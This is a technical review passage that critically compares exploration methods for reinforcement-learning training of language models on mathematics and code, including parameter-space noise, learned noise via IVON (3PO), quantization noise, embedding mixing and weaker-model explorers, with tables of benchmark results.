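To compare weight noise with token randomness, Bai and colleagues trained GRPO models at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.7. Performance fell above 1.5. They also tried different temperatures when testing a model. The table shows pass@256 for fixed weight noise and for the best temperature of each kind:

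| Benchmark | Average response (tokens) | Weight noise | Best training temperature | Best test temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 738 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 923 | 80.1% | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 1,030 | 62.2% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 1,978 | 81.6% | 72.7% | 71.7% |

They conclude that weight noise helps more as solutions get longer, because small token-level disturbances accumulate and disrupt the reasoning. The table gives little support for this. No method could have gained much on AMC 2023, where every score was already close to 100%. AIME 2025 had longer responses than OlympiadBench but a smaller lead over the best training temperature. The trend depends on AIME 2024, where 8.9 points amounts to fewer than three of the 30 problems.

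A few lucky attempts could produce that lead. Each model made 300 attempts per problem, or 9,000 in total. One correct attempt on each of three otherwise unsolved problems would add 8.5 points at pass@256, 4.3 at pass@128 and 2.1 at pass@64. The actual leads over the best training temperature were 8.9, 4.0 and 0.6 points.

In another comparison in the paper, fixed noise of 0.004 scores 74.6% on AIME 2024 instead of 81.6%, which would make the lead 1.9 points. The two results may come from different runs or from versions with and without the correction, but a seven-point gap at the same noise level shows how uncertain scores on this benchmark are.

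### Problems the base model never solved

Bai and colleagues also looked directly for new solutions. They selected AIME 2024 problems that the base model had failed in all 300 attempts and the PSN-GRPO model had solved at least once. They used Google's Gemini model to help compare the two models' attempts, and concluded that the successful attempts typically used approaches that the base model's attempts did not.

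Resampling and lucky guesses would produce some new successes without any new ability. The search doesn't control for either, for example with a second batch of samples from the base model or a batch from a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

The detailed example given for PSN-GRPO has faulty reasoning. The problem colours each corner of a regular octagon red or blue at random, and asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was red. The solution credited to PSN-GRPO counts 20 suitable colourings with two blue corners, 40 with three and 46 with four. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. With three blue corners, a rotation fails only if it moves one blue corner onto another. At most six of the seven possible rotations do that, so all 56 colourings work. Both sets of counts add up to 106, so the final answer of 371 is correct and a verifier would accept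 it. The mistake may be in the model's attempt or in the summary of it, but either way the example is poor evidence of a new strategy.

### Is consistency the cause?

The proposed advantage of weight noise is that it stays the same throughout a rollout. A direct test would keep the size of the noise constant and vary only how long each draw lasts, such as by comparing one draw per rollout with a new draw every 50 tokens. Bai and colleagues compared weight noise with temperature, which differs in several other ways. Temperature can't change how tokens rank by probability, and it affects every position according to a fixed rule.

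The older experiments suggest that lasting noise alone is not enough. Plappert and colleagues tested action noise that changed only gradually between steps. It did much worse than parameter noise on the running task, and agents using it never found a reward on the pole and car tasks. Parameter noise seems to have helped because it made the agent respond consistently to each situation. Such consistency is harder to define for a language model, which never reads the same text twice within a rollout.

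Noise can help even when it changes before every action. In *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017) trained Atari agents that learned how much noise to add to their weights. One agent, based on DQN, drew new noise before every action, and its median score over 57 games rose from 83 to 123, where 100 is human level. Another, based on A3C, kept each draw for several actions and improved only from 80 to 94. The two algorithms differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of how long the noise lasts, and Fortunato and colleagues caution that noise may have improved optimization as well as exploration.

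Weight noise can also make token sampling more random. *QeRL* (2025) stores weights in 4-bit formats to reduce the resources training needs, and the rounding errors, which act like a fixed perturbation of the weights, raised the entropy of the model's sampling. If a comparison doesn't match the entropy of the two methods, a gain from weight noise could therefore come partly from higher entropy.

Xu and colleagues ran a useful control, although they generated rollouts with a smaller model from the same family instead of adding random noise. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the explorer, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.0% for GRPO. When they filtered the small model's rollouts to be no more varied than the large model's, the score fell to 14.7%. The gain therefore depended on variety and not merely on using another model's text. But they measured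 variety by differences in wording and in final answers, so the control doesn't show that consistent reasoning caused the gain.

Noise in the input can also produce variation that lasts for a whole attempt, without adding noise to the weights. In *Beyond Policy Rollouts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add random noise to a real token's vector and insert the result after the problem, where it influences everything the model writes afterwards. They do this for four of the 16 rollouts in each group. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average pass@8 was 74.0%, compared with 70.9% for GRPO and 70.7% for GRPO at a higher temperature. On the 7-billion-parameter version, it was 78.0%, compared with 74.4% for GRPO. The method also discards the perturbed rollouts with the smallest advantages, which may account for some of the gain.

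Weight noise doesn't work well as the only source of variety. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tried this by giving each rollout its own perturbed model and always choosing the most probable token. The training reward oscillated wildly, and even the most stable run did markedly worse than one that combined weight noise with ordinary sampling.

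## Do learned noise or several models explore better?

PSN-GRPO gives every weight it perturbs the same amount of noise, and it generates each batch with a single perturbed copy of the model. The three Perturbed Parameter Policy Optimization (3PO) methods from Venkatkrishna and colleagues instead learn how much noise to give each weight, and two of them use several perturbed copies per batch. Other researchers get varied rollouts from rounding errors, altered inputs, or a different model.

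### How 3PO sets the noise

Ordinary training looks for the best single value of each weight. 3PO uses variational learning, which looks for a probability distribution over the weights. An optimizer called IVON replaces AdamW and maintains a Gaussian with a mean m and a standard deviation σ for every weight. The means act as the clean policy, and the trainer draws a perturbed copy from

θ̂ = m + σ·z, with z drawn from N(0, I)

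σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

Here h estimates the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends when that weight changes. A sensitive weight has a high h and gets little noise. The constant δ comes from weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The effective sample size λ sets the overall noise level. Variational learning minimizes the average loss under the distribution plus 1/λ times its KL divergence from a prior distribution, so a larger λ reduces the influence of the prior and narrows the Gaussian.

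In these experiments, h starts at 0.001 for every weight, and δ is 10⁻⁸, which is too small to matter. With λ = 10⁹, the noise starts at 1/√(10⁹ × 0.001) = 0.001. A weight whose h rose to 0.004 would get half as much noise. Raising λ tenfold reduces the noise by a factor of 3.2.

### One copy, several groups, or one mixed group

All three variants generate 16 rollouts per problem:

- B3PO draws one perturbed copy per batch, which generates all 16.
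- M3PO draws four copies, which generate four rollouts each. It computes advantages separately within each set of four, then averages the gradients.
- C3PO also takes four rollouts from each of four copies, but it computes advantages over all 16 together.

Suppose half of all perturbed copies always solve a certain problem and the other half always fail. Under B3PO, all 16 rewards are equal, and under M3PO, the rewards are equal within each set of four, so neither method learns anything from the problem. Under C3PO, the four copies all succeed or all fail only one time in eight, so seven groups in eight contain both successes and failures.

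A less extreme example allows a comparison with GRPO. Suppose the clean policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts. One perturbed copy in four solves it 20% of the time, and the others never do:

| Method | Rollouts that share a group | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16 from the clean policy | 1.6% |
| B3PO | 16 from one copy | 24% |
| M3PO | 4 from one copy | 15% |
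| C3PO | 4 from each of four copies | 47% |

The perturbed copies have an average success rate of 5%. If the clean policy had the same rate, 56% of its groups would contain a success, a higher share than C3PO's. Mixing copies within a group therefore recovers variety that a single draw would lose, but on hard problems it beats ordinary sampling only if the noise raises the average success rate.

### Results on mathematics and code

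Venkatkrishna and colleagues first fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5-Math, both with 7 billion parameters, on about two million examples with responses from DeepSeek-R1. They then ran RLVR on the DAPO problems for 559 steps. The table gives average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks, with the standard errors from the paper:

| Method | Olmo 3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 35.04 ± 0.51 | 32.72 ± 0.36 |
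| GRPO | 42.99 ± 0.51 | 45.37 ± 0.35 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 42.44 ± 0.53 | 42.98 ± 0.34 |
| GRPO with Polaris temperature rule | 41.47 ± 0.54 | 45.78 ± 0.32 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 42.29 ± 0.49 | 45.12 ± 0.37 |
| B3PO | 42.73 ± 0.48 | 46.19 ± 0.37 |
| M3PO | 43.22 ± 0.49 | 46.39 ± 0.36 |
| C3PO | 44.04 ± 0.46 | 46.88 ± 0.38 |

C3PO leads GRPO by 1.05 points on Olmo and 1.51 on Qwen. Using the errors listed for the averages, these leads are about 1.5 and 2.9 times the standard error of the difference. But those errors look too small. If the paper's errors for individual benchmarks are independent, each six-benchmark average has an error of about one point, and neither lead would be clearly larger than its standard error.

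These errors also leave out differences between training runs. Repeating GRPO and C3PO on Olmo with three random seeds gives better evidence. C3PO scored higher with every seed, by 0.89 points on average (p = 0.027), so the improvement on Olmo is probably real but small.

Most of the improvement comes from the AIME sets. The largest gain, 5.83 points on AIME 2026 with Qwen, is 14 more correct answers out of 240. On MATH500, C3PO scored slightly below GRPO with both models.

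The GRPO runs used AdamW, so the comparison also changes the optimizer. On Qwen, B3PO gets more than half of C3PO's gain without mixing copies in a group. A run that used IVON but generated rollouts from the mean weights would show how much of the gain comes from exploration.

On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, Olmo scored 9.5% before RL, 13.77% after GRPO and 15.17% after C3PO. C3PO passed GRPO's final score at step 162 of 270. The researchers suggest that exploration helps more on code because the starting model is weaker there.

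### Too much noise, too little noise, and running time

The amount of noise matters as much as the choice of variant. These are Olmo's averages on the mathematics benchmarks, where GRPO scored 43.0%:

| λ | Starting noise | B3PO | M3PO | C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.0032 | 41.9% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| 10⁹ | 0.0010 | 42.7% | 43.2% | 44.0% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.0003 | 42.2% | 43.6% | 41.4% |

C3PO collapsed at the highest noise level and fell below GRPO at the lowest. The middle level was already too noisy for C3PO on Qwen, so the main Qwen results use λ = 10¹⁰. The number of copies matters less, since two per group gave nearly all of the gain and 16 added little.

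C3PO needs only 0.8% more arithmetic than GRPO, but each step took 4.18 minutes instead of 2.72, about 1.5 times as long. The generation software handles one set of weights at a time, so it processes four small batches instead of one large one. If these step times also hold for code, C3PO reached GRPO's final score in about 92% of GRPO's total time, so its slower steps cancel most of the benefit of needing fewer steps.

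M3PO improved clearly when each of its four copies generated a full group of 16 responses. That version needs four times as much computation as GRPO, and the researchers didn't test GRPO with that much computation.

### Counting rescued problems

Venkatkrishna and colleagues measure exploration during training by pairing each method's run with a GRPO run. A problem counts as rescued if the method finds at least one correct rollout and GRPO finds none, and as lost if only GRPO finds one. The score is the number of problems rescued minus the number lost. In the comparison with M3PO, they cut GRPO's groups to four rollouts to match.

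The subtraction makes this a better measure than a plain count of new successes, because lucky differences between two runs roughly cancel out.

M3PO and C3PO rescued more problems than they lost throughout training. B3PO did so early, but its lead shrank later. The entropy bonus, Polaris and KL-Cov had no lasting net gain, and Polaris fell further and further behind GRPO. Polaris's higher temperature often produced rollouts with no readable answer. The entropy bonus kept rollouts readable late in training, but more of them were wrong.

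The measure's weakness is that it compares two models that have learned different things. Late in training, a method can rescue problems because its model has become more accurate, even if it explores no more than GRPO. This affects the early results less. A cleaner test would compare rollouts from a single checkpoint's unperturbed weights with rollouts from perturbed copies of those weights.

Ranking the methods by token entropy would have given a different order. On Olmo, token entropy fell rapidly under C3PO, the most accurate method, and on Qwen it was similar for GRPO and all the 3PO variants.

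### The off-policy cost of mixing copies

B3PO and M3PO compute each gradient with the same perturbed copy that generated the rollouts, so the noise causes no off-policy error. C3PO can't do this because four copies generate each group of rollouts. It draws a fifth copy for the update and computes the ratio of each complete rollout's probability under the fifth copy to its probability under the copy that generated it. The trainer drops rollouts with a ratio below 0.5 or above 2. In an early run without this correction, the training reward barely rose.

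The rule is strict for long texts because the ratio is a product over all tokens. In a 1,000-token rollout, the token ratios must average within 0.07% of 1. When noise makes a single token much more likely, PSN-GRPO gives that token a low weight and still trains on the rest of the solution, whereas C3PO can drop the whole rollout.

C3PO's correction therefore tends to remove the rollouts that noise changed most. These rollouts still affect training indirectly, because the trainer computes the advantages before it drops any rollouts. If it drops a group's only success, the 15 failures keep their negative advantages, and the model learns only what to avoid from that group.

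### The conflict over fixed noise

To test whether learning the noise matters, Venkatkrishna and colleagues also ran C3PO on Olmo with the same fixed noise for every weight, matched in size to the learned noise. The average was 42.12%, below GRPO's 42.99% and 1.9 points below normal C3PO. Bai and colleagues, however, report gains over GRPO from fixed noise. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

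| | PSN-GRPO | C3PO with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Olmo 3 7B, after fine-tuning on written solutions |
| Size of the noise | 0.004, in the MLP layers | About 0.001, throughout the model |
| Perturbed copies per group | One | Four |
| Model used for the update | Clean policy | A fresh perturbed copy |
| Correction | A capped weight for each token | Dropping whole rollouts |
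| Test | Pass@k up to k = 256 | Pass@1 |

The choice of metric explains part of the conflict. PSN-GRPO's clearest gains are in pass@k at large k, which the 3PO experiments don't test. With one attempt, fixed noise also hurt Qwen3-4B-Base in Bai and colleagues' results. But fixed noise improved pass@2 by 0.9 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the metric can't fully explain the conflict.

B3PO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the closest match to PSN-GRPO, since both use one perturbed copy per batch. It improved pass@1 by 0.8 points, so on this model a single noisy copy gave a small gain at small k in both studies. Fixed noise failed on a different model with C3PO, the variant most sensitive to differences between copies.

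That sensitivity may also explain why noise levels differ so much between the studies. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PSN-GRPO's noise was about 13 times the starting noise in 3PO. PSN-GRPO adds noise only to the MLP layers, but they hold roughly three quarters of the model's weights, so perturbing fewer weights doesn't offset the difference. PSN-GRPO can probably tolerate more noise because it doesn't drop a whole rollout over a few very different tokens.

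Learning the noise also seems unlikely to explain C3PO's 1.9-point advantage over fixed noise. After the supervised stage, fewer than 8% of the h values had moved more than 10% from their common starting value. Because σ depends on the square root of h, the noise in the remaining weights was within about 5% of uniform. The main RL runs discarded these differences and started from a constant h. IVON updates h as a slow running average, and the starting value still has about 95% of the weight in that average after 559 steps. Starting RL from the h values learned in the supervised stage made no clear difference.

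For most weights, learned noise was therefore probably close to fixed noise. The gap could come from the few weights whose noise changed a lot. It could also come from the optimizer, because IVON uses h to scale its updates too. Or it could be chance, since the fixed-noise result is a single run.

### Rounding errors as noise

*QeRL* freezes the weights rounded to 4 bits and trains only the weights that LoRA adds, so the rounding errors stay the same throughout training.

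To vary the noise, the method adds Gaussian noise to the scaling factors in the normalization layers, starting at 0.01 and decaying over the run. According to the paper, the noise changes with every forward pass. Since each new token takes a forward pass, this noise would change within a rollout, while PSN-GRPO's stays constant.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after GRPO training of two Qwen2.5-Instruct models. NF4, MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit formats:

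| Stored weights and training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, LoRA | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| NF4, LoRA | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| MXFP4, LoRA | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| NVFP4, LoRA | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| NVFP4, LoRA, added noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |
| 16-bit, all weights trained | 84.4% | 91.2% |

*QeRL* states that 4-bit models consistently outperform 16-bit ones under LoRA, but in this comparison only NVFP4 does. If rounding noise were generally helpful, the other two formats should also have benefited. However, on the 7-billion-parameter model, they had reduced accuracy more than NVFP4 before training, so any benefit from exploration may have been too small to offset this. The added noise improved accuracy by 2.3 points on the larger model, or about 30 of the 1,319 test problems, but by only 0.4 points on the smaller one. The *QeRL* conference abstract limits the claim about exploration to LoRA-based RL.

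Rounding causes no off-policy error in QeRL, because the same 4-bit model generates the rollouts and receives the update. The error does arise in *QuRL*, which speeds up generation by using a quantized copy to produce rollouts for a full-precision model. *QuRL* has to adjust the clipping range to the ratio between the two models' probabilities to keep training from collapsing in long runs.

### Mixing token embeddings

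*N-GRPO* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) alters the model's input during generation rather than its parameters. After writing a token, a language model normally takes that token's embedding, the vector that represents it, as its next input. At a random 10% of positions, N-GRPO instead feeds in a weighted average of the most probable token's embedding and the two embeddings most similar to it. The weights are the three tokens' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If those probabilities are 0.60, 0.03 and 0.01, the weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the input changes little. It changes more when the model is undecided between similar tokens.

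The researchers trained four models and averaged results over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, N-GRPO | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, N-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.6% | 54.1% | 77.4% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.2% | 66.6% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 13.3% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 37.9% | 29.0% | 63.0% | 63.5% |

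Pass@32 rose for every model, but accuracy fell for three of the four. Qwen3-1.7B-Base started at 28.0% accuracy, so N-GRPO improved its accuracy very little. N-GRPO's pass@32 advantage over GRPO may come partly from changing the model less during training, although pass@32 also rose above the untrained model's 61.1%.

N-GRPO avoids most off-policy error by recording each mixed vector and feeding the model the same vector during the update. But at mixed positions, the output text contains the most probable token instead of a sampled one, so the rollouts aren't pure samples from the policy. The trained model also has to work without mixing at test time. Mixing at every position lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@32 from 79.2% to 77.3%.

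Liu and colleagues, who add a single noisy vector after the problem, accept more off-policy error because their update removes the vector and treats the text as if the model had written it from the problem alone. They multiply the advantages of these rollouts by a constant of at most 1 instead of using importance weights. The constant scales every token's update equally, whether or not the vector made that token more likely. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method reached 65.5% pass@1, compared with 64.9% for GRPO. The gain at pass@8 was much larger.

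### Smaller models as explorers

Xu and colleagues use a frozen smaller model to generate the rollouts for a larger model at the start of training. They chose this after finding that Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter base model solved more AIME problems than the 8-billion-parameter one when both had at least 32 attempts. The small model's share of the rollouts falls from 100% to zero over the first half of training, after which the large model learns only from its own rollouts.

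Besides its gain on AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter model with the 1.7-billion-parameter explorer beat GRPO by 10.4 points on AIME 2025 and 4.2 on MATH500. These gains are much larger than 3PO's, but the baseline is weak. The GRPO-trained model scored only 57.3% on MATH500, while Zhu and colleagues got 64.8% from GRPO on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The explorer may have sped up gains that a longer or better-tuned GRPO run would have reached anyway.

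The evidence that small models use more varied strategies is also indirect. In 64 attempts at each AIME problem, 58% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers were distinct, compared with 48% for the 14-billion-parameter model. But a weaker model makes more mistakes, and different mistakes count as distinct answers, so the gap may not reflect more varied strategies.

The off-policy error is larger here than with small weight noise, because the two models have different weights throughout and the large one keeps changing. When the small model generated every rollout in the run, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and then fell. Switching abruptly to the large model's own rollouts also did worse than switching gradually.

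### Openings from weaker models

A trainer can avoid much of this error by letting the other model write only the beginning. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the target model a weaker model's unfinished solution on 20% of the training problems. They cut each solution where the target model's average token entropy drops most from one step to the next, just before the target model adapts to the unfamiliar text.

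The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| Openings by Gemma-2-2B | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| Openings by Llama-3.2-1B | 38.2% | 69.1% |
| Openings by Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.9% | 67.2% |
| Openings by Qwen2.5-7B itself | 38.1% | 68.8% |

Gemma's openings recovered about two thirds of the pass@128 that GRPO had lost, but the trained model still fell short of the base model. A judge model rated most of the openings by Gemma and Llama as unhelpful or misleading, so the gain is unlikely to come from good advice. Shen and colleagues conclude that openings help because they are unfamiliar, and that this explains why those from the Qwen family work less well. The evidence is weak, since Llama's openings beat the target model's own by only 0.3 points at pass@128.

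A difference in measures may explain why their result also seems to conflict with that of Xu and colleagues, whose explorers came from the same family as the large model. Xu and colleagues report only pass@1 after training, and by that measure the openings from Qwen2.5-1.5B did almost as well as Gemma's.

The target model writes the continuation itself, so learning from the continuation involves no off-policy error. But the model practises on openings it won't see at test time. When every training problem had an opening, instead of 20% of them, pass@128 fell from 70.7% to 68.5%.
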